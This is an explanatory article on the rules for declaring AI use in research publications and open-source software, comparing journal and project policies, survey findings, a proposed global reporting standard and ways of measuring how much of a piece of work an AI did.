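# When the Use of AI Must Be Declared in Research and Software

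## What it means to declare AI use, and why people ask for it

A declaration of AI use is a statement in which the people responsible for a piece of work describe how AI helped them make it. Researchers put declarations in their articles or in letters to journal editors. Programmers attach them to code they submit to software projects, and some employers want them from staff. In a short declaration, researchers might state that they used a named model to correct their English, or to write the script that analysed their data, and then checked the output. The threshold, meaning the kind or amount of AI use that must be declared, varies widely between institutions.

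The AI in question is usually a language model, a system trained on a great deal of text that can write and edit prose and code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar. With a chatbot like this, a person types a request, reads the reply and decides what to do with it. An agent takes a task and works through many steps with little human direction, opening files, running code, reading the error messages and trying again. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) give coding as an example of work that agents can already do with some planning and autonomy. The difference matters for declarations because someone who uses an agent may see only the result, whereas someone who pastes a paragraph from a chatbot has at least seen the paragraph.

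Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared store with a full history, and each recorded change is called a commit. An outsider who wants to change the project sends a pull request, a proposed set of commits for the project's maintainers to review. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, accept the change ("merge" it), ask for revisions or turn it down. Much like a journal's reviewers, they have limited time to decide whether to trust a stranger's work.

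### Authors, citations and logs

A declaration of AI use is easy to confuse with authorship, credit and accountability. An author claims credit for a work and must answer for it if it turns out to be wrong. Declaring that a model drafted a passage gives the model neither credit nor accountability, and the person who signs the work is still responsible for that passage.

A citation directs readers to a source they can look up. A chatbot's reply is poorly suited to citation because readers usually cannot retrieve it, and the same question may get a different answer later. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), the rules that the Science family of journals revised in November 2023 kept a ban on citing sources written in whole or in part by AI, and also asked authors to declare their own use of AI.

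Provenance records are logs or signed data that software makes during the work, whereas a declaration is a person's account, often written weeks later from memory, and can leave things out. Logs are more complete, but they don't show whether anyone understood the AI's answers. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues are drafting a common standard for what researchers themselves should declare, and they treat automated tracking as a separate project.

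### How the demand arose

The first rules were a reaction to researchers naming ChatGPT as a co-author, which began within about two months of its release. Journals had already published such articles when *JoGH policy on the use of artificial intelligence in scholarly manuscripts* (Marušić, 2023) set out the position of the *Journal of Global Health* in early February.

*Nature* ruled in January 2023 that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria" (quoted in *Can an artificial intelligence chatbot be the author of a scholarly article?*), because an author is accountable for the work and a model cannot be. Anyone who used one should document that use in the methods section, or in another suitable place if the paper had none. *Science* was much stricter. In *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023), the journal announced that authors could not use AI-generated text,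 figures, images or graphics, and that a breach would be scientific misconduct "no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works". Sankaran (2023), in *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies*, noted one exception, for data sets that researchers had deliberately generated with AI for a study. Elsevier, another large publisher, allowed authors to use a model to improve readability and language but not to interpret data or draw conclusions.

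Other bodies backed *Nature*'s version within weeks. According to UKSG (2023), the preprint server arXiv pointed out that a program can neither take responsibility for a paper nor agree to the site's terms and conditions. In February, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, also argued that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot state whether it has a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement (COPE, 2023). Authors should therefore name the tool, explain how they used it, and accept full responsibility for whatever it produced.

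Most publisher rules today elaborate the 2023 formula that AI cannot be an author, but authors must say how they used it. *Science* did not accept disclosed AI use until 16 November 2023, when it began asking for the tool, its version and the full prompt, which was more detail than *Nature* had requested. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* now asks for an explicit AI statement in every paper it publishes, though Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) promise in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that authors will face no "penalty" for using AI.

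In March 2023, *Academic publishers are missing the point on ChatGPT*, a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, made a complaint that still has force. Publishers had focused on whether a chatbot could be an author, it argued, but hardly any researchers wanted to list one, and at least some of the papers that did looked like experiments to test the limits. Many more researchers wanted to know whether and how they could use a chatbot to develop and write their research.

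If a human author is accountable for every word, it isn't obvious why readers need to know which words came from a model, especially since authors don't usually declare spell-checkers. The best answer is probably that authors can be held accountable for an error only after someone finds it, and a declaration can help people find it.

### How common AI use has become

In 2023, declaring AI use marked a paper as unusual. It no longer does, at least in the fields that researchers have measured. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) studied about 1.2 million biomedical papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing or editing.

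Their method relies on words that language models use unusually often. Based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. So out of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have been expected to lack the word, and 17 of those contained it. Even if a model inserted "these" every time, it must have been used on at least 17/67 of abstracts, or about 25%. Using large sets of such words, and full papers instead of abstracts, raises the estimate to 89%.

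One polished paragraph is enough to put a paper among the 89%. The method also depends on guessing how people would write now if language models had never existed, and people may have picked up words that models use often by reading their output. It doesn't show whether AI had any part in the research itself. The same caution applies to astronomy, where *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) puts the share for 2025 at 54%, with estimates as low as 36% or as high as about 80% under other assumptions.

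Scientists use AI for more than writing. Nearly half of the more than 600 scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science* said they use some form of AI every day. Most of the authors work at Google, which sells AI, and keen users may have been more likely to answer the survey. But a separate sample of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini model also showed scientists using it for analysis and coding as well as for manuscripts.

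The change has been faster for code. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher. But it counts first drafts, not lines of code, and a person may have rewritten much of a draft before anyone merged it. GitHub's activity totals also generally include private repositories, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) noted, so a volunteer-run public project may see a different mix.

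Given these numbers, readers learn little from the bare statement "we used AI." A useful declaration has to say which part of the work involved AI, what the AI was used for, and how much its output was checked. The right amount of detail depends on what the reader needs the declaration for.

### What a declaration is for

People want declarations to serve several purposes and do not always distinguish between them. Weaver and colleagues report that when the group drafting the standard consulted researchers, there was significant discussion about whether the main purpose was accountability, reproducibility, ethical transparency or all three.

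In science, the most familiar reason for declaring AI use is to let others reproduce the method. If a model sorted a thousand interview answers into categories, then the model, its version and its instructions are part of the method, and nobody can repeat the study without them. Hufton (2023), in *No artificial intelligence authors, for now*, separated this kind of use from help with writing, and wanted it described transparently in the methods section, backed by open code, model files and data. That openness is often impossible with a commercial chatbot, because the company keeps the model private and may withdraw it within a year or so. A later researcher can then repeat the procedure but not reproduce the exact output. The same details are still useful, as the International Science Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* points out, because they show which published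 work relied on a model later found to have a serious fault.

Another reason to ask for declarations is to give credit accurately. Researchers have long acknowledged work that is not their own, and the consultation paper treats declaring AI help as an extension of that habit, alongside declaring funders and conflicts of interest. The norm is meant to stop people from taking credit for ideas or skills they did not supply, since the model gains nothing from being acknowledged. This matters a great deal in a doctoral thesis and less in a bug fix, where users mostly care whether the program works.

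Reviewers and maintainers have a more practical need to know which work to check most closely. Models produce errors that read smoothly, including references to papers that do not exist, and a reviewer who knows that a model compiled the bibliography will check it. Reviewers have little time for this. GitHub acknowledged in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) that the rapid growth in contributions had strained several communities, and described new settings that let a project cap the number of open pull requests. Agent-started pull requests can also take longer to read, since about 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of others, according to Rojas's figures. Declarations are a limited warning, however, because careless contributors, whose work most needs a second look, may also be the least likely to make them.

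Software projects also ask for declarations because of copyright. Many ask contributors to sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. Contributors who wrote every line themselves can sign it with some confidence, but those who took lines from a model may not know whether it has reproduced someone else's code under a licence that the project cannot accept. The size of this risk is unsettled. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, mentions that in September 2026 a group of coders lost a case against Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. But a project that finds copied code in its repository still has to deal with it, and declarations of AI use narrow the search.

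Overseers want to know which work got little human checking. An overseer might be a research-integrity committee, a manager, or a safety team at a company whose agents do much of the engineering. The AI's share of the work is a poor guide to how well people checked it. A model may have drafted every sentence of a report that three people then checked line by line, while a report written entirely by hand may rest on one analysis script that nobody read. An overseer should worry more about the second report, so a declaration has to show which people made the decisions and who checked what.

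### One study, several thresholds

Suppose a hospital researcher uses a language model for three tasks in one study. It polishes the English in her article. It writes a forty-line script that drops patients with incomplete records and calculates the averages, and she runs the script without reading it. When one result surprises her, the model suggests an explanation, which she thinks over and adopts.

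Suppose a researcher uses AI to polish her paper, write a script that nobody reads, and suggest an explanation that she adopts after weighing it. Which of these uses matters depends on why someone is asking. A colleague who wants to reproduce the study needs to know about the script but not the polishing, and if the researcher publishes the script itself, naming the model that wrote it adds little. For credit, she should declare the explanation, however carefully she weighed it. A reviewer looking for errors should know about the script, mainly because nobody read it. If the researcher had tested it line by line, there would be much less reason to flag it, even though the model's contribution would be the same. The script creates a licence risk only if she releases it for others to use. If the model is later found to garble drug names, even the polishing becomes worth knowing about.

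The International Science Council paper describes two opposing views on when AI use should be declared. Some people would require a declaration only when AI helped to write the final product, and others whenever anyone used it at any stage of the research or writing. Under the narrower rule, researchers must declare that AI polished their English but not that it wrote a script they never read, although the script matters more for almost every purpose except crediting the prose. The wider rule covers both, but it also covers every search query and comma corrected with AI, so reviewers have to find the script among them.

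## Choosing the test for what must be declared

Few institutions fully adopt either of those views, and most of their rules use one of six tests. Some rules require authors to declare any AI use, and others exempt a few minor uses. Some list the tasks that must be declared, while others leave authors to judge whether their AI use was substantive, meaning that it affected the content, results or judgements of the work and not only its wording or format. Others depend on how much of the deciding and checking people did. The most permissive rules require contributors to declare only that they accept responsibility for the work.

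Two invented cases make the tests easier to compare. In the example paper, a language model polished all the text. An agent wrote 1,800 of the 2,000 lines of analysis code, which one of the researchers then tested. A model proposed one of the study's three hypotheses. A model also screened 4,000 abstracts to decide which earlier studies to include, and people rechecked 400 of them. The example patch is a 120-line change to an open-source program. An agent drafted 100 of the lines, and the contributor rewrote 30 of those and ran the software tests.

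### Any use, with or without exceptions

The simplest rule to write is that any use of AI must be declared. The norms in *AI and authorship* require authors to disclose any generative AI they used in the research or in preparing the manuscript, from chatbots to analytic agents. The publisher Frontiers wants authors to acknowledge any AI tool they use, according to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*. In software, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) records that the pandas project, which maintains a widely used data analysis library, requires contributors to disclose any automated tool they use.

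Any-use rules have the advantage that authors don't decide whether their own AI use matters. Someone who pasted in an AI-written discussion section has a strong incentive to see it as a light edit, but must declare it anyway. The drawback is that nine in ten biomedical papers show signs of AI help, so there may soon be so many declarations that reviewers stop reading them.

Authors also regain discretion when they decide what counts as AI. Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025), in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, interviewed 18 journal editors, most of them at health professions education journals. The editors saw no need to declare spelling and grammar tools, which one said had "been around forever". Another pointed out that this exemption leaves the author to work out what AI is.

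Exempting routine help avoids many trivial declarations. *Nature* exempts "AI assisted copy editing", which in the 2023 wording of its policy covers changes to human-written text for readability, style, grammar and tone, but not "generative editorial work". The publisher Sage goes by the type of tool, so its authors must declare generative tools such as ChatGPT but not assistive ones such as Grammarly. This rule is easy to follow, but readers care about what the tool did, and both products can now fix a comma or draft a paragraph.

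Lists of exempt activities can also be hard to apply because exempt and declarable uses can overlap. Matsubara (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require a declaration when authors use AI to "create, review, revise, or edit" but not when they use it to check grammar and spelling. An author who asks a model to fix a paragraph's grammar and accepts a reordered sentence has arguably used it for both grammar checking and editing.

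Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, would widen the exemption to all revision of existing text for grammar, style and readability. They argued for mandatory disclosure in 2023, but now think that writing tools are becoming like word processors, which nobody acknowledges, and that authors cannot keep track of which sentences a model touched. A blanket statement that ChatGPT improved the readability doesn't help reviewers decide where to look, but it may lead them to infer that the authors are not native English speakers and mark the paper down.

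Their best argument is the worry about bias, because that harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong. They also argue that a rule is superfluous if journals cannot police it, but this argument is weaker. Journals can't easily police the use of AI in data analysis either, and Hosseini himself has argued elsewhere that declaring it should be mandatory. Their exemption also depends on a clear distinction between revising text and creating it. They think the distinction holds because a model produces what users ask for, though they concede in a note that revision can introduce errors and that authors must check for them.

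Journals could also ask for different disclosures at different stages. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors tell editors about all AI use, and tell readers only in proportion to the risk that it influenced the science. For writing help, Hosseini and colleagues instead want an optional checkbox that stays hidden from editors and reviewers until the paper is published. The choice depends on whether one trusts editors to ignore declared AI use when they judge a paper. One editor in the interviews said that the submission form promised that ticking the AI box would not affect the decision, but that colleagues had discussed papers behind the scenes because the authors had used AI.

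### A list of tasks

With a list, authors can look up a task instead of deciding for themselves whether their use of AI was minor. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, built one from researchers' opinions. They asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 research tasks from 1 (AI use need not be disclosed) to 5 (it always should be). The respondents rated each task in three versions. One did not mention human involvement. In the "high" version, the author supplied most of the contribution and initiative and checked the AI's output closely. In the "low" version, the AI supplied most of both and the author checked loosely.

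The average rating was 2.95, close to "sometimes needed". Generating synthetic data sets scored 4.02, proposing new hypotheses 3.54, creating or editing code 2.96 and identifying relevant literature 2.46. On average, low involvement raised a rating by 0.49 and high involvement lowered it by 0.44. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that journals and conferences make disclosure mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5, recommend it for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and leave it optional below that. Disclosure would then be mandatory for three of the 21 tasks, recommended for thirteen and optional for five.

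The cut-offs are the points at which an average rounds to the next label on the scale, so a task is "mandatory" if its average answer rounds to "usually needed". New hypotheses pass that cut-off by 0.04. Even the average of all the ratings has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so another sample of the same size could easily move hypotheses down a category.

A bigger problem is that the categories ignore involvement, which affected ratings in the survey. The table adds the average shifts due to involvement to the eight tasks' scores that Mohapatra and Pruthi report exactly. It assumes that each score is the rating given when involvement isn't mentioned. If the scores are instead averages across all three versions, the figures change by less than 0.02.

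| Task | Score | With high human involvement | With low human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate synthetic data | 4.02 (mandatory) | 3.58 (mandatory) | 4.51 (mandatory) |
| Propose hypotheses | 3.54 (mandatory) | 3.10 (recommended) | 4.03 (mandatory) |
| Translate a paper | 3.31 (recommended) | 2.87 (recommended) | 3.80 (mandatory) |
| Clean and reformat data | 3.24 (recommended) | 2.80 (recommended) | 3.73 (mandatory) |
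| Create or modify figures | 3.00 (recommended) | 2.56 (recommended) | 3.49 (recommended) |
| Create or edit code | 2.96 (recommended) | 2.52 (recommended) | 3.45 (recommended) |
| Transcribe recordings | 2.93 (recommended) | 2.49 (optional) | 3.42 (recommended) |
| Identify literature | 2.46 (optional) | 2.02 (optional) | 2.95 (recommended) |

Five of the eight tasks change category when involvement changes. Code stays at "recommended" throughout, so a script that nobody read is treated the same as one that a researcher checked line by line. This is partly an artefact of using one average shift for every task. For data analysis, the group that includes code, the median rating rose by a full point when involvement was low. That increase would take unread code close to 4, well into the mandatory range.

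The respondents chose to take part, and their average age was under 27. Seventy of the 109 had at most three years of research experience. Their answers are a fair record of what young computer scientists expect of one another, but a medical journal should repeat the survey among its own authors before using the numbers, as Mohapatra and Pruthi advise other venues to do.

Lists go out of date as well. One editor whom Lingard and colleagues interviewed mentioned authors who have a model review their manuscript before submitting it, and none of the 21 tasks covers that. An agent that plans a study, writes the code, runs it and drafts the results does several of the tasks in one run, and its user may not know where one task ended and the next began.

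### Judging whether the use was substantive

Rules based on substantive use leave authors to judge which uses they must declare. In an influential version, Resnik and Hosseini's *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* (2025) divides AI use into cases where declaration is mandatory, optional or unnecessary. Declaration is mandatory only when the use is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when someone directly employs the tool with a specific purpose in mind. It is substantial when it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports the study's findings, or when it directly affects the content of the work. The paper gives three criteria for recognising substantial use, any one of which makes declaration mandatory: researchers used AI to make decisions that directly affect the results, to generate content, data or images, or to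 analyse content, data or images.

Declaration is optional when AI only edits existing text for grammar, spelling or organisation. On the natural reading, it is unnecessary for AI that people use unintentionally, such as the ranking software in a search engine.

The criteria are concrete enough to settle many cases, but "generating content" is broad. It covers both a diagram of the laboratory and an invented data set, though Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents rated figures a full point below synthetic data. Strictly, a polished sentence is also generated content that directly affects the publication. Declaring AI editing can be optional only if "content" means what a sentence claims and not how it reads, and authors have to supply that interpretation themselves.

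All 18 editors in the interviews thought that authors must declare substantial use, but they defined "substantial" differently. Some drew the line at "intellectual" work, and one called the distinction between superficial and substantive use "a very gray line". The same editor wondered whether some authors don't declare their use because they don't know where the threshold is.

### The proposal for a global standard

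*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues), released for public consultation in July 2026, proposes a more careful version of the substantive-use test, for peer-reviewed articles only. Under this test, authors should disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting.

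A use of AI is substantive, and authors should disclose it, if a disciplinary peer (a reviewer or reader from their own field) would reasonably need to know about it to understand how they did the research or to assess whether the published work is reliable and valid. This test is better than asking authors whether their AI use was important, since authors are poor judges of their own shortcuts. It also lets the answer vary by field. Weaver and colleagues give the example of language editing, which may be routine in most subjects but substantive in philosophy, where an argument can depend on the exact wording.

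Authors should pay particular attention to judgement that they delegated to a model. If a model made or influenced a decision that would normally fall to an expert, the use counts even if a researcher later validated the result. The abstract screening in the example paper is a clear case, since people normally decide which studies a review includes. An earlier draft, in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Seghers, Weaver and Perkins, 2026), did not have the clause about later validation. Without it, authors could have reasoned that work they had checked was their own and declared nothing.

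Authors should also consider how much AI affected the meaning, interpretation or results at any stage, from study design to the article's figures and code. Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting are generally exempt because they don't affect meaning.

The remaining consideration is the cumulative effect of many small uses, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption for polishing. Suppose a model polishes two hundred paragraphs and occasionally changes "may reduce" to "reduces". No single edit would concern a reviewer, but the paper now claims more than its authors first wrote. The exemption no longer applies once the meaning has changed, but authors will know that only if they compare the versions. Weaver and colleagues advise disclosure when in doubt and treat the threshold as a minimum, so authors can always declare more.

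They rejected a numerical limit because a number is meaningful only if it can be calculated reasonably objectively, and they see no single or clear way to calculate what proportion of a study's outcomes AI influenced. In the example paper, AI wrote 90% of the code, proposed a third of the hypotheses and made the first decision on every abstract, so whether the paper exceeded a 50% limit would depend on which of those figures its authors used. The next section covers the measures that do exist.

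The peer question covers method and reliability but not credit, as the example paper's AI-proposed hypothesis shows. If the researchers tested the hypothesis properly, the result is no less reliable for having started with an AI's suggestion, and a peer could understand the methods without knowing who proposed it. But choosing hypotheses is expert work, so the consideration about delegated judgement favours declaring the AI's role. A reader who wants to know whose idea it was has to rely on the other parts of the threshold.

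In Vancouver, the organisers read out statements and asked about a hundred participants to stand along a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree". Two of the statements concerned whether a chemical engineer, and then a philosopher, should have to disclose language polishing. (The slides disclose that ChatGPT wrote the arguments for and against these two statements and three of the others.) Participants asked why a standard should single out AI among all the tools researchers use, and whether anyone can know the risk of an AI use in advance. The second question is a serious difficulty for the peer test, because reviewers most need to hear about the uses that went wrong without the authors noticing, and authors are most likely to think those uses harmless.

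The consultation closed on 16 October 2026. According to *AI disclosure in research* (2026), a notice from STM, the scientific publishers' trade association, a third round on a draft text was due by the end of the year. By early December, neither the results of the second round nor a draft of the planned "Vancouver Standard" had appeared. The timetable shown in May had publication in December 2026, but by July Weaver and colleagues expected to be refining the draft into early 2027.

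Even with an agreed threshold, a declaration may not tell readers which choices AI shaped, which is what some of them most want to know. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but don't ask for this information, and proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work.

### How much people did

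A rule can base the duty to declare on how much of the initiative, decisions and checking came from people, rather than on what the AI did. The best support for this test comes from researchers' opinions. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, respondents saw less need for disclosure when human involvement was high and more when it was low, in every phase of research. The test also suits reviewers with little time, who mainly want to find work that nobody checked.

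A test based on human involvement usually relies on people to judge their own involvement. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people short descriptions of reading and writing situations and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the AI's part. Readers saw more need than writers did. When the writer let the AI lead instead of steering it, readers thought disclosure more necessary, while writers thought it less necessary. If that carries over to research, authors will be least inclined to declare AI use when readers most want them to. It may not carry over completely, since the situations were hypothetical and concerned texts such as cover letters, tutorials and blog posts.

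How much effort the writer put in made no significant difference to either group. People cared whether the writer could have produced the AI's contribution alone, and how much of the AI's text went directly into the final version. So a rule that exempts authors from declaring AI use because they worked hard on the prompts would probably not satisfy readers.

Steering AI is different from using it intentionally in Resnik and Hosseini's sense. A researcher who deliberately hands a whole analysis to an agent and comes back for the results has used AI intentionally but barely steered it. Their rule requires her to declare this use, and readers in the experiment would also want her to.

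Checking is just as hard to define. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, presented by Weaver, Perkins and Seghers in another Vancouver session, sets out four levels of claims that authors can make about their oversight. From lowest to highest, these are accepting responsibility, inspecting the output, checking the process and evidence, and reproducing or cross-checking the result. "We reviewed all AI output" could mean any level from the second to the fourth. A rule based on human involvement would have to specify which level makes a declaration unnecessary, and a level that is suitable for a translated questionnaire may be far too low for a statistical model.

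### Accepting responsibility and declaring nothing

Some projects do not require contributors to declare any use of AI. Cypress, a tool for testing web applications, lets contributors use AI without restriction or disclosure, and holds them responsible for the correctness, testing and maintainability of their changes. Such explicit waivers are rare. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) counted 13 among 281 open-source AI policies, against 137 that require disclosure. Another 131 give no guidance on disclosure, which may amount to a waiver in practice.

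The argument for these rules is that users care whether the code works, and contributors who must answer for a change have a reason to check it, whatever tools they used. The rules also need no definition of AI and don't penalize people for admitting they used it. Their weakness is that people can take responsibility for 2,000 lines they have never read, and reviewers get no hint that they should read those lines more carefully. According to the Vancouver slides, "you can only be accountable for work you can meaningfully verify."

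The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of this test for published text. Article 50(4) requires organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and the text has undergone human review or editorial control. It also does not apply to uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime.

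The exemption does not depend on how much of the text AI wrote. A newspaper can publish an article written entirely by a model without a label if an editor reviewed it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility. Without that review, the newspaper must add the label. The paragraph sets no minimum for the review, so outsiders cannot easily tell a quick skim from a full fact-check.

The Act's original timetable made Article 50(4) applicable from 2 August 2026. The medical review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that the separate duty in Article 50(1), which covers people who interact directly with an AI system, has applied since the same date. National law can be much stricter. According to the review, a 2025 Italian law requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, even if a doctor has checked the result.

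Most research articles would probably be exempt from the legal duty to label, even when their subject is of public interest, because authors and editors review the text and a publisher takes responsibility for it. Journals can still require a declaration. The example paper could need no label by law, but its authors would still have to declare the polishing to a journal that requires disclosure of any AI use.

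### Sorting the two cases

The table shows what each test requires for the example paper and the example patch. The task list, the substantive-use criteria and the peer question were written for research, so the table applies them to the patch by analogy.

| Test | Polished text | Analysis code | Hypothesis | Abstract screening | Example patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare |
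| Any use except copy-editing | Exempt | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| Task list with the survey's cut-offs | Optional | Recommended | Mandatory | Unclear | Recommended |
| Intentional and substantial use | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| A peer's need to know | Exempt unless meaning changed | Declare | Probably declare | Declare | Declare |
| Human involvement | Depends on rereading | Less need | Depends on who weighed it | Declare | Borderline |
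| Responsibility only | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The task list works worst for abstract screening. Its closest entries make declaration optional for identifying literature and recommended for summarising or analysing it. But screening determines which evidence the study rests on, and nobody rechecked 3,600 of the abstracts. Even if the 400 were a random sample and people found no mistakes in them, the error rate among the rest could plausibly be as high as about 0.75%, or 27 wrong decisions. One wrongly excluded trial can change the conclusion of a review. A peer needs to know that a model did the screening, how many abstracts people rechecked and how they chose them.

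The tests for what must be declared give different results for AI-written analysis code, depending on whether checking the code removes the need to declare it. If a researcher has checked the code thoroughly, its origin arguably doesn't matter, any more than it matters which colleague wrote it. But checks find only the errors that someone thought to look for, and readers can't judge whether the checks were adequate unless they know that no one on the team wrote the code. This argument for declaring is stronger in research, where the code may run once, on one data set, and produce a number that nobody can check independently.

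It is weaker for the example patch, because maintainers will read the change before they merge it and users will run it for years. Seventy of the 120 lines are still as the agent drafted them. The contributor ran the tests, but that doesn't show that she understood those lines. Under pandas' rule she must disclose the agent. Electron, a framework for building desktop applications, encourages contributors to note AI tools that "meaningfully assist" them, and drafting 70 of the lines would surely qualify. At Cypress she could submit the same patch without mentioning the agent.

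## Measuring how much of the work the AI did

Open-source projects that want AI use declared seldom ask how much the AI did. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, counted 122 items that policies call for in a declaration. Of these, 56 were a description of the use, 40 the name of the tool and only 16 the extent of the AI's part. Even rules about extent can leave unclear what to measure. RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust, wants contributors to state the "extent that the work was AI-assisted". The maintainers of mypy, a tool that checks Python programs for type errors, close newcomers' pull requests that are "mostly generated" by a model with little human input. The example patch may or may not be mostly generated, depending on what is counted.

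### Four figures for one patch

Suppose the example patch stops a program from losing its users' settings. The contributor traced the bug and chose the fix. She worked for 110 minutes, and the agent ran for 10.

| Measure | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the first draft | 100 of 120 lines | 83% |
| Lines that survive as the agent wrote them | 70 of 120 lines | 58% |
| Working time | 10 of 120 minutes | 8% |
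| Design decisions | None, if she chose the fix | 0% |

All four figures are correct. The first is closest to GitHub's count of agents' first drafts. It is useful to someone looking for copied code, who needs to check all 100 lines because a copied line is still copied after its variables are renamed. It is less useful to a reviewer judging the code itself, because 30 of those lines no longer exist as the agent wrote them.

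The second figure describes the code that the reviewer will read. A policy proposed for Ansible, a tool for managing many computers at once, takes this approach, requiring disclosure when a significant part of a contribution comes from AI output "without significant changes". Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. Suppose every line has eight words and the contributor altered one word in each of the 30 lines. The agent's surviving share is then 58% counted by lines, but 80% (770 of 960) counted by words.

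People can also lower the surviving share without improving anything, for instance by renaming variables. A contributor who reads a good draft closely and finds nothing to fix will report a higher AI share than one who hastily fixes a bad draft, so a reviewer who treats a high figure as a warning would worry about the more carefully checked patch.

Working time gives some idea of the human effort, but it understates the AI's part because agents are fast. If next year's agent does the same job in 5 minutes, the AI's share falls to 4%, although it has done just as much. One could instead count the time a person would have needed to write the agent's code. If that is four hours, the AI's share becomes 240 of 350 minutes, or 69%, but this figure depends on how accurate the four-hour guess is. Neither measure shows the reviewer how the contributor spent her 110 minutes. She may have spent them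 all tracing the bug, without reading the agent's code.

The AI's share of the decisions matters most for credit, and it is the easiest measure to get wrong. The 70 lines of code contain many small choices, such as what the program does when the settings file is missing or when two copies of the program write to it at once. If the agent made nine such choices and the contributor made the main one by choosing the fix, the agent's share is 90%. She might still honestly say that the AI decided nothing, because she chose the fix. Bugs often come from the small choices, and she may not know that anyone made them.

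The size of the whole also matters when AI's share is given as a percentage. House House, the studio behind the video game *Big Walk*, estimated that it coded "well under 0.1%" of the game using language models, according to PC Gamer's *Big Walk developer reveals it used generative AI 'sparingly'*. In a program of a million lines, 0.1% is a thousand lines, which could be harmless or could include the part that handles payments. *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) describes one of the uses, a fix of about ten lines for a slowdown at sunrise and sunset. Nineteen jurors of the Independent Games Festival had pledged not to vote for games developed with generative AI, and their pledge covers help of this kind. A small percentage doesn't help someone who objects to any use of AI, or a player who only wants to know whether the game runs well.

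The same ambiguity affects companies' claims about how much of their code AI writes, and it is why Weaver and colleagues rejected a numerical limit for research. Reviewers learn more from knowing which parts AI wrote than from a percentage. Godot is an open-source engine for making video games, and its *Pull request rules and guidelines* tell contributors to disclose "which part of your submission wasn't fully authored by you". For the example patch, the contributor could state that the agent wrote the function that saves the settings, and that they tested it but did not rewrite it. This takes no more effort than working out a percentage, and the reviewer knows where to start reading.

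### Listing the tasks

Another approach is to describe the AI's part by the tasks it did. Counting those tasks fails in the same way as the percentages, because the result depends on how the work is divided. If fixing the bug consists of finding the cause, choosing a fix, writing the code, testing it and describing the change, the agent did one task of five. If writing the code is split into the code itself, its comments and its tests, and the agent wrote all three, it did three of seven. It is therefore better to list the tasks without counting them, as the main classification schemes do.

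The publishers' scheme covers the least. STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) sorts AI help with a manuscript into nine activities:

- improving the language
- drafting text
- translating the manuscript
- making illustrations
- tidying the presentation of data
- visualising data or results
- tidying code
- suggesting references
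- presenting AI-generated content as though it were original research data

The classification sets no threshold. Each publisher decides which activities to allow, which authors must declare to editors, and which they must declare to readers. The classification makes recommendations only for the two ends of the list, both carried over from the association's 2023 guidelines: authors need not disclose using AI to improve their language, and publishers should prohibit presenting AI content as real data.

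The scheme's exclusions are its most useful part, because they distinguish uses that a vague declaration would not. Drafting covers summarising another publication's argument for the manuscript, but not summarising documents as part of the research. The scheme also separates illustrating ancient farmers from plotting real measurements. Changes to code count as tidying only if the code still does the same thing.

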